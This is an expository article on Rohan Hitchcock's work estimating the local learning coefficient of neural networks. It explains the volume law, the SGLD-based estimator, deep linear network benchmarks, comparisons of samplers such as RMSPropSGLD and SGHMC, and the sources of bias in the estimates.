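# Rohan Hitchcock on estimating the local learning coefficient in practice

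## What the local learning coefficient is and how it is estimated

Rohan Hitchcock is a mathematician and machine learning researcher. Much of his published work is about the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of how freely a neural network's weights can move near a given setting before its predictions get worse. His 2022 master's thesis at the University of Melbourne, listed on the mathematics website The Rising Sea as *Differentiation, Division and the Bicategory of Landau-Ginzburg Models*, was in pure mathematics. He then took up a PhD with the university and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, on machine learning that speeds up particle simulations. The university's page *Rohan Hitchcock* lists Jonathan Manton as his supervisor. His recent papers give his affiliation as Resolution, a nonprofit that works on aligning superintelligent AI. According to Resolution's founding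 statement, its people come from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Team and from Timaeus, a group that applies the mathematics behind the LLC to AI alignment. Resolution was founded in May 2026, according to its job-board profile on Built In Charlotte, *Resolution*.

Hitchcock's work on the LLC is mainly two joint papers. In *Emergence of Computational Structure in a Neural Network Physics Simulator*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2025) used the LLC to follow parts of a network as they formed during training. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) tested how accurately the LLC can be estimated. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) applied the same sampling method to a different quantity, how a network responds to a change in its data.

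### Loss landscapes and degenerate minima

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts its data. The loss landscape is the surface formed by treating each weight as one dimension of a space and the loss as the height at each point. A minimum is a point where no small change to the weights lowers the loss.

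The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at a point, and it describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. At a nondegenerate minimum, the loss curves upward in every direction, like a bowl. At a degenerate minimum, the Hessian is singular (its determinant is zero), so the loss is flat to second order in at least one direction. The loss may still rise in that direction, but more slowly than a parabola, or it may not rise at all.

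Hitchcock and Hoogland list some reasons why neural networks have degenerate minima everywhere. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights going into such a unit and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's function unchanged. This freedom exists at every point of the loss landscape, but other kinds exist only at some points. If a unit outputs zero for every input in the data, its outgoing weights can take any value without effect. If two units have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. Because of these local kinds of freedom, two trained networks of the same design can differ in degeneracy.

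### Defining the LLC by volume

Take a minimum w₀ and a small region around it. Now collect all the weights in the region whose loss exceeds the loss at w₀ by at most some tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume they fill. As the tolerance shrinks, the volume shrinks too, by the law

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

Here λ is the LLC, which is always a rational number, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and c is a constant. The general law comes from Sumio Watanabe, the founder of singular learning theory, the statistical theory of models with degenerate minima. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023; published at AISTATS 2025) adapted the law from the whole space of weights to the neighbourhood of one point and introduced the estimator described below.

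For a model with a single weight w and loss w², the loss stays within ε of its minimum when w lies between −√ε and √ε. The volume is the length of this interval, 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. Cutting the tolerance 100-fold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, shrinks the interval 10-fold, from 0.2 to 0.02. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4, and the same cut shrinks it only about 3.2-fold, from about 0.63 to 0.2. This minimum is degenerate because the second derivative of w⁴ at zero is zero, and its lower LLC reflects the wider range of weights with near-minimal loss.

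Lau and colleagues also interpret λ in terms of information. Specifying the weights to within a smaller error takes more bits, and when m = 1, halving an already small error takes λ additional bits. A minimum with a low LLC therefore takes little precision to specify, and in this sense they call the LLC a measure of complexity.

The logarithm in the law can appear only when a model has at least two weights. The smallest possible two-layer network without nonlinearities multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. If the right answer is always zero, its loss is w₁²w₂² up to a constant factor. The loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the minima form a cross. Where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area with loss at most ε is 4√ε × (1 − ½ log ε). The logarithmic term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2 at the centre of the cross. A two-weight model with a nondegenerate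 minimum would have λ = 1 there.

That last figure follows the general rule that λ is d/2, half the number of weights, at a non-degenerate minimum. The loss there is approximately quadratic, so the weights within tolerance fill an ellipsoid. Each of its d axes has a length proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). The curvature affects only the constant c, which is proportional to 1/√(det H), where H is the Hessian, so sharp and shallow non-degenerate minima have the same LLC. When the minimum is degenerate, det H is zero and this formula no longer applies. Along a flat direction, the low-loss region shrinks more slowly than √ε or doesn't shrink at all, so λ is less than d/2.

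The number of flat directions bounds λ but does not determine it. Suppose the Hessian has rank r, so that the loss curves in r independent directions. Each of these adds 1/2 to λ, and the other d − r directions together add between zero and (d − r)/4. The lower bound is an old result; the forum post *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient* contains a proof of the upper one. For a network with 100,000 weights and a Hessian of rank 50,000, λ could be anywhere from 25,000 to 37,500, depending on the terms of the loss beyond second order.

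### The estimator

Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a space of a million dimensions. The one known exact method, a technique from algebraic geometry called resolution of singularities, is intractable for most models. Lau and colleagues replace the volume with an average:

λ̂ = nβ × (average of Lₙ(w) over sampled weights − Lₙ(w₀))

The hat marks an estimate. Lₙ is the loss averaged over a dataset of n examples, w₀ is the setting of the weights under study, and β is the inverse temperature, normally 1/log n with the natural logarithm. The estimate is the average rise in loss when the weights are disturbed, multiplied by nβ.

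Everything depends on how one disturbs them. The samples have to come from the tempered posterior, a probability distribution over weights proportional to

exp(−nβ Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w₀‖²)

The first term makes weights with a high loss unlikely. At β = 1 it is the ordinary Bayesian likelihood, and a smaller β tempers it, so samples can move further up the sides of the valley. The second term is a Gaussian prior centred on w₀, and the localization strength γ sets how heavily it penalises distance from this starting point. Without the prior, samples could drift along a flat valley floor or into another valley, and the estimate would no longer describe w₀.

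We can recover the volume exponent λ from an average loss. Ignoring the prior, suppose that V(ε) = cε^λ. The volume in which the loss exceeds its minimum by about t is then proportional to t^(λ−1), and the posterior weights it by exp(−nβt). The excess loss t therefore has a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), and the estimator multiplies this mean by nβ to get λ. For a loss of w², the posterior is a normal distribution, the mean of w² is 1/(2nβ), and the estimator returns 1/2. For a loss of w⁴, the mean loss is 1/(4nβ), and the estimator returns 1/4.

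Lau and colleagues derive the formula in a different way that explains the choice of β. They start from the free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the total (unnormalised) posterior mass near w₀. For large n it grows like nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n, so subtracting the first term and dividing by log n would isolate λ. The free energy is hard to compute, but Watanabe showed in 2013 that the average of nLₙ(w), taken at β = 1/log n, has the same leading terms. Substituting that average for the free energy gives the estimator.

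Hitchcock and Hoogland use n = 10⁶ and β = 1/log n in their tests. Since log n is about 13.8, β is about 0.072 and nβ is about 72,400. If the sampled weights have an average loss 0.01 higher than the loss at w₀, the estimate is 72,400 × 0.01, or about 724. A non-degenerate minimum in a network with 100,000 weights would have an LLC of 50,000, and the average loss would have to be about 0.69 higher than the loss at w₀ to produce that estimate. Because the loss difference is multiplied by nβ, an error of only 0.001 in the average loss changes the estimate by about 72.

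### One step of the sampler

To draw from the tempered posterior one needs a sampler, and the basic choice is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. Starting from w₀, it repeats the step

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (ε/2) × [nβ gₜ + γ(wₜ − w₀)] + √ε ηₜ

Papers in this field use ε for both the tolerance on the loss and the sampler's step size; from here on it means the step size. The vector gₜ is the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of the data, and subtracting it moves the weights downhill. The γ term pulls them back towards w₀. The last term adds new Gaussian noise ηₜ to every weight at each step. Without this noise, the weights would move to the bottom and stay there. The noise keeps moving them back uphill, and for small steps the balance between noise and gradient should make the visited weights follow the posterior.

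Suppose the loss is again w², with w₀ = 0, nβ = 72,400, γ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, and the weight is currently 0.01. The gradient is 0.02, so the downhill term moves the weight by −0.00072. The prior's pull is only 0.000000005, which is negligible here, but it would be the only restoring force along a perfectly flat direction. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.001, which is larger than the downhill move. The next weight is therefore about 0.0093, give or take 0.001. Over many steps, the weight should vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.0026, giving an average loss of 0.0000069 and an estimate of 1/2. A step of this size spreads the weight slightly too widely, so a long run with exact gradients would settle at about 0.52.

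A full estimate takes thousands of these steps. One discards the early part of the run, averages the loss over the rest, subtracts the loss at w₀ and multiplies by nβ. Older samplers compute the gradient over the entire dataset at every step, which takes too much compute for modern networks. Lau and colleagues point out that an SGLD step takes roughly as much compute as an ordinary training step. They reduce the compute a little further by using the batch loss, which is already computed for the gradient, instead of the loss on the full dataset. Hitchcock and Hoogland do the same, and also compute the loss at w₀ on a single batch.

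### Watanabe's theorem

The estimator also has a theorem behind it, from the same 2013 paper by Watanabe. If β equals a positive constant divided by log n, the estimator is asymptotically unbiased: as n goes to infinity, the mean of λ̂ over possible datasets approaches the true λ. As Hitchcock and Hoogland state it, the main conditions are these:

- The point w₀ is a local minimum of the population loss, which is the expected loss over everything the data source could produce, as opposed to the loss on the n examples at hand.
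- The prior confines the weights to a compact (closed and bounded) region in which no point has a lower loss than w₀.
- No equally good point in the region has a lower LLC than w₀. If one did, the volume around it would dominate as the tolerance shrank.
- The log-probabilities that the model assigns are analytic functions of the weights, meaning that power series describe them locally, and all the best weights in the region make the same predictions.

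In practice, researchers depart from nearly all of these assumptions. A Gaussian prior discourages distant weights without excluding them, so the region is not compact, and Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge that their experiments fall outside the theorem for this reason. ReLU units have a kink at zero, which breaks the analytic condition as written. Researchers usually take w₀ from training, which lowers the loss on the dataset rather than the population loss, and then use the same data to estimate the LLC. Lau and colleagues concede that this reuse loses something, but saw no ill effects in their experiments. When researchers track the LLC during training, most of the points they measure are not minima of either loss.

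The theorem also concerns the exact posterior average, which SGLD only approximates. Existing proofs that SGLD converges rely on assumptions that degenerate landscapes tend to violate.

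## Testing the estimate where the true value is known

Hitchcock and Hoogland test samplers on deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by one matrix after another, because the true LLC of these networks can be worked out mathematically. They also prove that the usual convergence proofs for SGLD do not apply to these networks when they have more than one layer.

### What the convergence proofs assume

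The usual proofs need the gradient of the log-posterior to grow at most linearly with distance, so that going twice as far out makes the slope at most about twice as steep. Yee Whye Teh, Alexandre Thiéry and Sebastian Vollmer's proof asks for a function V with bounded second derivatives that satisfies, everywhere in weight space,

‖∇V‖² + ‖∇log π‖² ≤ C·V

where π is the posterior and C is a constant. A function with bounded second derivatives grows at most quadratically, so the gradient of log π can grow at most linearly. Other proofs assume a global Lipschitz condition: the gradients at any two points differ by at most a constant times the distance between the points. This also rules out faster than linear growth.

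In a deep linear network with N layers, each entry of the product of the matrices is a sum of terms that contain one weight from every layer, so the entry is a polynomial of degree N. The loss is a squared error, which doubles the degree to 2N. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the highest-degree terms cancel with probability zero when the inputs come from a continuous distribution. The gradient therefore has degree 2N − 1, which is 3 for two layers and 19 for ten. It is linear only when N = 1, so the only deep linear networks the proofs cover are those with one layer. These networks don't need an estimator, because every minimum is non-degenerate and the LLC is half the number of weights.

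Older results show that this algorithm can break down, which doesn't follow just because the assumptions of a proof fail. In 1996, Gareth Roberts and Richard Tweedie showed that unadjusted Langevin sampling, which has no check that rejects bad steps, can diverge to infinity when the gradient grows faster than linearly. In 2011, Martin Hutzenthaler, Arnulf Jentzen and Peter Kloeden proved a related divergence for Euler's method, the step-by-step approximation that SGLD uses.

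A loss of w⁴ shows how this happens. If we ignore the noise and the prior, each step with nβ = 72,400 and ε = 10⁻⁶ changes the weight by −0.1448w³. From w = 4, the first step overshoots the minimum and lands at about −5.3. The next three steps land at about 16, −565 and 26 million.

For this to start, though, the weight has to get beyond about 3.7. The posterior's standard deviation is only about 0.035, so in practice a run that starts at the minimum will never go that far. A global convergence proof has to cover the distant region because it concerns all of weight space, whereas the LLC depends only on the neighbourhood of w₀.

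Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore propose to study local sampling, meaning whether the sampler represents the posterior correctly near its starting point. They don't have a local theorem yet. They note that it might be possible to prove convergence for weights confined to a bounded region, but such a proof wouldn't explain their own results, since nothing in their experiments confines the weights. They see understanding what determines the region a chain explores in practice as central to explaining why these samplers work.

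### A network with a known LLC

Without a theorem, one can test samplers on problems with known answers. A deep linear network with matrices W₁, …, W_N computes the single matrix W_N⋯W₁. If its task is to reproduce a target matrix B, the optimal weights are all the sets of matrices whose product is B. There are infinitely many of these even for a small network, because multiplying one layer by an invertible matrix and the next layer by its inverse leaves the product unchanged. The network therefore has a highly degenerate loss landscape even though it computes a simple function.

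Miki Aoyagi published a formula in 2024 for the lowest LLC among all the optimal weights. Suppose that all N layers have the same width h and that the target has rank k, meaning that its outputs fill a k-dimensional space. The formula then reduces to

λ = k(2h − k)/2 + (N + 1)(h − k)²/(4N) + N·f(1 − f)/4

where f is the fractional part of (h − k)/N. For a single layer this gives h²/2, half the number of weights, as it should. Extra layers add weights but tend to lower the LLC. With width 5 and a target of rank 1, going from one layer to four raises the number of weights from 25 to 100, while the lowest LLC falls from 12.5 to 9.5. Lau and colleagues plotted the same trend for random networks with up to 800 hidden layers.

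Aoyagi's general formula, for layers of unequal width, is complicated. In *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) found that the lowest LLC it gives is simply half the codimension of the set of optimal weights. The codimension is the number of independent conditions that the weights must satisfy for their product to be B.

### An example with two layers of width 5

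The LLC can differ between optimal weights of the same network. In a small example, which doesn't come from either paper, the network has two layers of width 5 and the target has rank 1. The network has 50 weights, so a non-degenerate minimum would have an LLC of 25.

If W₁ has rank a, its outputs fill an a-dimensional space. W₂ has to send all but one of those dimensions to zero, so its own rank is at most 6 − a. The set of optimal weights therefore consists of five pieces, one for each way of choosing two ranks that add up to 6. On each piece there are three kinds of condition:

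- (5 − a)² conditions give W₁ the rank a.
- 5 − a conditions ensure that W₁ loses no information that the target needs.
- 5a conditions fix what W₂ does to the outputs of W₁.

| Rank of W₁ | Rank of W₂ | Conditions | Half the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 16 + 4 + 5 = 25 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 + 3 + 10 = 22 | 11 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 + 2 + 15 = 21 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 + 1 + 20 = 22 | 11 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 + 0 + 25 = 25 | 12.5 |

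The pieces meet because a small change to a matrix can raise its rank but can't lower it. A point therefore lies on every piece whose two ranks are at least as high as its own, and its LLC is half the smallest number of conditions among those pieces.

If both layers have rank 1, the point lies on all five pieces and the LLC is 10.5. Aoyagi's formula gives the same value, 4.5 + 6 + 0 = 10.5. If W₁ is invertible, W₂ has rank 1 and the point lies only on the last piece, so the LLC is 12.5. This value can be checked directly, because near such a point W₁ and the product W₂W₁ can replace W₁ and W₂ as coordinates. The loss is then quadratic in the 25 entries of the product and doesn't depend on W₁, so the LLC is 25/2. If the ranks are 4 and 1, the point lies on two pieces and the LLC is 11.

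### Special and generic parameters

Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark contains two kinds of optimal weights. The first kind, special parameters, have the lowest LLC that the architecture and target allow. To build them, Hitchcock and Hoogland draw a depth, a common width h and a rank k of at most h/2. Every layer starts as the same diagonal matrix, with k ones followed by zeros. Any product of consecutive layers then has rank k, the lowest possible when the product of all the layers has rank k. Such a point lies on every piece of the optimal set, like the point with LLC 10.5 above, so Aoyagi's formula gives its LLC.

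For generic parameters, the authors give each layer its own random number of ones, between 1 and h, and shuffle its rows and columns. They start again if the product of all the layers is zero. Aoyagi's formula gives only a lower bound at these points, so the authors have to find out which pieces of the optimal set each point lies on, using theory collected in Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi's paper. The key object is the rank pattern, a list of the ranks of all products of consecutive layers. For three layers it contains the ranks of W₁, W₂, W₃, W₂W₁, W₃W₂ and W₃W₂W₁. Each piece corresponds to a maximal pattern, one in which no rank can go up without another going down while the rank of the full product stays fixed.

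Finding these patterns is an integer optimization problem. A solver finds the pattern with the largest sum of ranks for which the full product keeps its rank, no rank is below that of the point, and some set of matrices has these ranks. (In the width-5 example, the last requirement is that the two ranks add up to at most 6.) The authors then add a constraint that excludes this solution and run the solver again, repeating both steps until no solutions are left. The piece with the fewest conditions determines the LLC.

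At this stage the weights are all zeros and ones, very unlike those of a trained network. The authors therefore apply a random change of basis, replacing each Wᵢ with PᵢWᵢPᵢ₋₁⁻¹, where the P matrices are random and invertible. Each P combines a random rotation or reflection, a stretch along each axis by a factor between about 0.61 and 1.65, and another random rotation or reflection. The limits on the stretch keep the weights numerically stable.

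The P matrices cancel between layers, so only the first and last affect the product. The ranks don't change, and neither does the LLC, as Lau and colleagues prove in general. A smooth, invertible change of variables multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, which can change the constant c in the volume law but not the exponent λ. The first and last matrices also change the target, which changes the loss, but again only by a bounded factor.

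### The design and the earlier tests

The tests use four classes of special networks, with roughly 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million weights, and one class of generic networks with up to about 10,000. The authors generated 100 learning problems, each with a random architecture and random optimal weights. They also generated special parameters at the size of the generic ones to compare the two kinds in similar networks. Each run starts exactly at an optimum, which removes imperfect training as a source of error.

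Lau and colleagues had already tested their estimator on deep linear networks of up to 100 million weights and reported that it was accurate. But they took random optimal weights and compared the estimates with Aoyagi's value, which is only a lower bound on the true LLC at such points. They acknowledged this and said they didn't expect LLCs to differ much among the optimal weights of a deep linear network, but did not know this for certain.

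Close agreement with the minimum doesn't show that the individual estimates were right, because the LLC at a particular point can be substantially higher. In the width-5 example, the LLC is 12.5 at the point with an invertible first layer, while the minimum is 10.5. Compared with the minimum, a perfect estimate at that point would look 19% too high, and an estimate that was 16% too low would look perfect. The gap can be wider in deeper networks. If the target is zero and all layers but one are invertible, the LLC is h²/2 at any depth, but in a wide network Aoyagi's minimum falls towards h²/4 as the depth increases.

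The first version of Hitchcock and Hoogland's paper, from July 2025, had the same problem. They generated networks much as Lau and colleagues did, reducing the rank of each layer with probability one half, and gave Aoyagi's formula as the LLC at all the resulting weights. A two-layer network would have exactly one reduced layer about half the time, much like the 12.5 case. In the revised version, they use the formula only for special parameters, where it is exact, and compute the LLC of generic parameters separately.

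### What the benchmark leaves out

The method for generic parameters doesn't scale because the number of maximal patterns grows too quickly, even though each optimization problem is manageable on its own. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi's description of the pieces makes it possible to count them when all layers have the same width. With five layers and a target of rank 1, there are 8,855 pieces at width 20 and about 16.7 million at width 140 (roughly 98,000 weights). A generic point lies on only some of these pieces, but the solver still has to find each one. For networks of 100,000 weights or more, the benchmark therefore covers only the most degenerate optimal weights.

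A second limit is that the LLC of a deep linear network is always half the local codimension, which in general is only an upper bound. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call these networks "mildly singular" for this reason. The benchmark therefore cannot include a loss like w⁴, whose minimum is a single point on a line, so half the codimension is 1/2 but the LLC is 1/4. A sampler could do well on every deep linear network and still handle a minimum like this badly. Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge that deep linear networks may not capture every form of degeneracy, and call for a wider set of benchmarks.

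The test still requires more than counting the directions in which the loss curves. In the width-5 example, the Hessian at the special parameters has rank 9, which only bounds the LLC between 4.5 and 14.75. A sampler therefore has to pick up the higher-order shape of the loss to arrive at 10.5.

Some of this geometry also occurs in ordinary networks. ReLU units that are active on every input behave linearly, so layers of them have the same degeneracies as a deep linear network. Units that never activate create a different kind of degeneracy, which depends on the data and has no counterpart in the benchmark. The network can also match the benchmark's targets exactly. This guarantees that all the best weights make the same predictions, as Watanabe's theorem requires, but Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable that assumption is for real data.

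## Choosing a sampler and settings, and recognising a bad estimate

SGLD uses the same step size for every weight, which works badly when the loss is steep in some directions and almost flat in others. Suppose the loss along one direction is cw², with nβ = 72,400, ε = 10⁻⁶ and γ = 1 as before. Ignoring noise, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by about 1 − 0.0724c. If c is above about 28, the weight overshoots further each time and the run diverges. If c is 0.0001, the weight takes about 140,000 steps to settle, but a run in Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark has only 50,000. Because the run starts at the minimum, the weight would still be too close to it at the end, and this direction would add about 0.24 to the estimate instead of 1/2. A larger step size would make the weight settle faster but cause more steep directions to diverge.

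### How the other four samplers change the step

RMSPropSGLD gives each weight its own step size. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics for Deep Neural Networks*, borrowed the idea from RMSprop, a common training algorithm. For each weight, the sampler keeps a running average v of the squared gradient and divides the base step size by its square root:

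vₜ = b vₜ₋₁ + (1 − b) gₜ²

εₜ = ε / (√vₜ + a)

The decay rate b is close to 1 (0.99 by default in Li and colleagues' version), and the small constant a caps the step size at ε/a when gradients vanish. The sampler then takes an ordinary SGLD step, using εₜ for both the gradient term and the noise. For a loss of cw², the typical gradient grows as √c, so a 10,000-fold difference in curvature becomes a 100-fold difference in how fast the weights settle.

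The division also limits the step size. A large gradient immediately raises the average that divides it, so with b = 0.99 the loss gradient can move a weight by at most 5εnβ in one step, or about 0.36 with the numbers above, however steep the loss. But the method rescales each weight separately, so it can't separate a steep direction from a flat one if both combine the same weights.

AdamSGLD uses the same step sizes and also replaces the current gradient with a running average of recent ones. The original algorithm, from *Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics Algorithms with Adaptive Drifts* (Kim, Song and Liang, 2020), instead keeps the ordinary gradient, adds an Adam-style term to it and gives every weight the same amount of noise, so findings about one version may not hold for the other.

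SGHMC gives the weights a momentum p, which carries over from step to step:

pₜ₊₁ = (1 − α)pₜ − (ε/2) × [nβ gₜ + γ(wₜ − w₀)] + √(2αε) ηₜ

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + pₜ

The friction α sets how quickly momentum fades. With low friction, the sampler can travel a long way along a flat valley, where SGLD would wander back and forth. SGNHT adjusts the friction as it runs, raising it when the momentum is too large and lowering it when it is too small. This can compensate for some of the extra noise from computing gradients on small batches.

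### Results on the benchmark

Hitchcock and Hoogland measure an estimate's accuracy by its relative error, (true LLC − estimate) / true LLC, so an estimate of 900 for a true LLC of 1,000 has an error of 0.1. Their main results are for special parameters, which are the most degenerate optimal weights. For models with 10 million weights, every sampler had a mean relative error near zero at some step size, but RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes.

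SGLD was accurate on average only at step sizes where a significant fraction of its runs diverged and returned NaN ("not a number"). The average can include only the runs that returned a number, so it doesn't reflect these failures. Someone measuring a single network at these step sizes would have a substantial chance of getting no estimate.

A mean error near zero can also hide large errors in opposite directions. The mean error was therefore compared with its standard deviation, leaving out step sizes at which 10% or more of the estimates were NaN. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD again did better, with accurate means and less spread.

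In the larger models, they also had a higher order preservation rate over a wider range of step sizes. This rate is the share of pairs of networks whose estimates are in the right order, and guessing would give about half. Both samplers began to order networks well at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate estimates, so a run that is too short to give the right value may still rank networks correctly. The test is fairly lenient, though, because the 10-million class includes networks with 2 to 20 layers and widths from 500 to 2,000, whose LLCs can differ by a large factor. Two checkpoints from the same training run may be much closer together.

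The advantage doesn't grow steadily with size. It is less clear at 100,000 weights than in the larger classes, and narrower at 100 million than at 10 million. The authors suggest that the best sampler may depend on the scale of the problem. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports a similar test, which used deep linear networks to choose settings. It found that RMSPropSGLD did better than SGLD and that b and a made little difference within a certain range.

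The ranking changes on small networks, with 2 to 5 layers and widths of 5 to 50, where Hitchcock and Hoogland compared special parameters with generic ones. SGHMC and SGNHT did best across both kinds. SGLD was about as good at generic parameters but underestimated the LLC at special ones, and raising its step size mostly produced more failed runs. All five samplers gave more variable estimates at special parameters.

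In this comparison, each sampler used the step size that gave it the best average accuracy, which can be found only when the true LLCs are known. In practice, one also needs to be able to tell when a sampler's step size is wrong.

### Signs of a bad estimate

The authors prefer RMSPropSGLD to AdamSGLD, even though the two have similar accuracy, because its failures are easier to recognise. Above a certain step size, RMSPropSGLD's loss trace develops large spikes and its estimates rise orders of magnitude above d/2, half the number of weights, which is the highest possible LLC at a minimum of the loss. AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, and its loss traces don't clearly show that the step size is too large, so an estimate that is 30% too high could easily be mistaken for a correct one.

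Lau and colleagues, who also had SGLD chains "blowing up", looked at a different sign: how often a Metropolis test would have accepted the sampler's steps. Some samplers use this test to accept or reject each proposed step so that the samples follow the posterior. SGLD skips the test, but the acceptance rate can still be computed. Some of their runs had unusually low rates, a possible sign of instability.

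Comparing estimates from separate chains is another check. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *interpreting complexity*, SGLD chains give significantly different estimates when the settings are bad. Agreement is weaker evidence that the settings are good, because chains that all start at w₀ and stop too early will give the same underestimate. The loss trace may still be rising at the end of such a run. A negative estimate means the average sampled loss was below the measured starting loss, either because w₀ is not a minimum or because the starting loss came from an unlucky batch.

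### Where the bias comes from

Slow exploration could explain why SGLD underestimates at special parameters, since these have many directions in which the loss rises very slowly. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD consistently overestimate at generic parameters, and Hitchcock and Hoogland say they have no explanation for this. They are inconsistent about how these two samplers behave at special parameters, reporting no clear overestimate in their discussion but a mild one in their figure captions.

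One possible explanation is a missing correction term. Without a correction, a sampler whose step size depends on the current weights spends too little time where its steps are large. Li and colleagues' algorithm corrects for this with a term, Γ, that measures how the step sizes change as the weights move. The benchmark's pseudocode for RMSPropSGLD omits Γ.

Researchers disagree about whether this matters. *Sampling via Stochastic Interpolants by Langevin-based Velocity and Initialization Estimation* (2026) treats the term as negligible when b is close to 1, because one new gradient barely changes a long running average, and notes that implementations usually omit it. Rensmeyer and Niggemann (2024), in *On the Convergence of Locally Adaptive and Scalable Diffusion-Based Sampling Methods*, argue that with very small steps, the weights hardly move while the average updates. The average then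 follows the current gradient, so the step size depends on the current weights. *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) also describes such samplers as biased without the correction.

For a single weight, Rensmeyer and Niggemann show that leaving out Γ divides the sampled density by the step-size factor. This factor is largest where the gradient is smallest, so the sampler draws too few points near the minimum. If the factor is exactly 1/|gradient|, a loss of w² gives samples with density proportional to |w| exp(−nβw²). Their average loss is 1/(nβ), so the estimate is 1 instead of 1/2. A loss of w⁴ also gives 1, instead of 1/4.

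This is an extreme case. Noise from small batches keeps the average squared gradient from falling to zero near the minimum, so the real bias should be smaller. Its direction fits the overestimates at generic parameters, and slow exploration might offset it at special ones, but the benchmark doesn't test this. Computing Γ roughly doubles the time and memory of each step. In the published version of their paper, Rensmeyer and Niggemann say a simple fix restores convergence for most of these algorithms with a similar kind of overhead. Freezing the step sizes after burn-in would be a test that needs less computation, because Γ is zero when they are constant.

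A separate problem is that the SGHMC pseudocode adds too much noise. With a gradient term of ε/2, sampling the posterior requires noise of √(αε), but the pseudocode uses √(2αε), as does the SGNHT pseudocode. Implemented as written, the SGHMC step doubles the average excess loss once a chain has settled, so the estimate for a loss of w² is again 1 instead of 1/2. The paper reports accurate SGHMC estimates, so either its code differs from the pseudocode or choosing the step size by accuracy hid the effect of the extra noise.

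Computing gradients on batches also adds error. *Quantifying the mini-batching error in Bayesian inference for Adaptive Langevin dynamics* (2021) describes the bias from batch gradients in SGLD as larger than the bias from finite step size. If s is the standard deviation of a weight's gradient across examples, batches of m examples add noise that is nβ s√ε / (2√m) times as large as the intended noise. With the benchmark's nβ and batch size, and ε = 10⁻⁶, this ratio is about 1.6s. The batch noise therefore adds less than 3% to the noise variance when s = 0.1, but more than triples the variance when s = 1.

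The starting loss also comes from a single batch of 500. If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.1 across examples, the batch average is typically off by 0.0045, which shifts the estimate by about 320. This error averages out over many runs but stays fixed within one, so a longer run won't remove it. If the data contain no noise, a perfect network has zero loss on every batch and the error disappears.

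Finally, even a perfect sampler would have small biases. For a loss of 0.0001w², the prior's pull lowers the fully settled estimate from 0.5 to about 0.47. Because the prior isn't compact, the chain can also reach more distant regions with a different LLC. The logarithm in the volume law lowers the estimate by roughly (m − 1)/log(nβ), where m is the multiplicity. For the loss w₁²w₂², with both weights between −1 and 1, perfect sampling at nβ = 72,400 gives 0.42 instead of 0.5. In a network with an LLC in the thousands, this correction is negligible unless m is also very large.

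### A test on a language model

To see whether the results carry over to other networks, Hitchcock and Hoogland trained a small language model on the Pile, a large collection of text. The model was a four-layer, attention-only transformer with eight attention heads per layer, which move information between positions in the text. They estimated the LLC of a single head at checkpoints throughout training, holding the other weights fixed. They used SGLD and RMSPropSGLD at step sizes of 10⁻⁴, 3 × 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³ and 3 × 10⁻³.

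They present results for the second head in the third layer. RMSPropSGLD gave more consistent curves across step sizes than SGLD, and its loss traces had fewer spikes. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD returned NaN, whereas SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values without an obvious warning.

No true LLC value is available for comparison here, so the test measures stability, and a sampler could be consistently wrong. The step sizes also aren't directly comparable. RMSPropSGLD divides ε by the size of recent gradients, so 10⁻³ gives a different actual step in each sampler, and the four values may suit RMSPropSGLD better. The test is encouraging, but one head out of 32 isn't enough to show which sampler is best for language models.

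The d/2 check still works for a single head. The model represents each position with 256 numbers and each head works with 32, so a head has four 256 × 32 matrices, or 32,768 weights excluding biases. An estimate above half that, 16,384, must be wrong.

### Two sets of settings

The benchmark's settings are far from the only ones in use. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, tracked the LLC of small transformers that learn to do linear regression from examples in their input. They used SGLD with very different settings:

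| Setting | Benchmark | Regression transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Chains | 1 | 8 |
| Steps per chain | 50,000 | 4,000 |
| Steps discarded | 45,000 | 2,500 |
| Batch size | 500 | 1,024 |
| Localization strength γ | 1 | 0.01 |
| nβ | about 72,400 | 30 |
| Step size ε | varied | 0.00005 |

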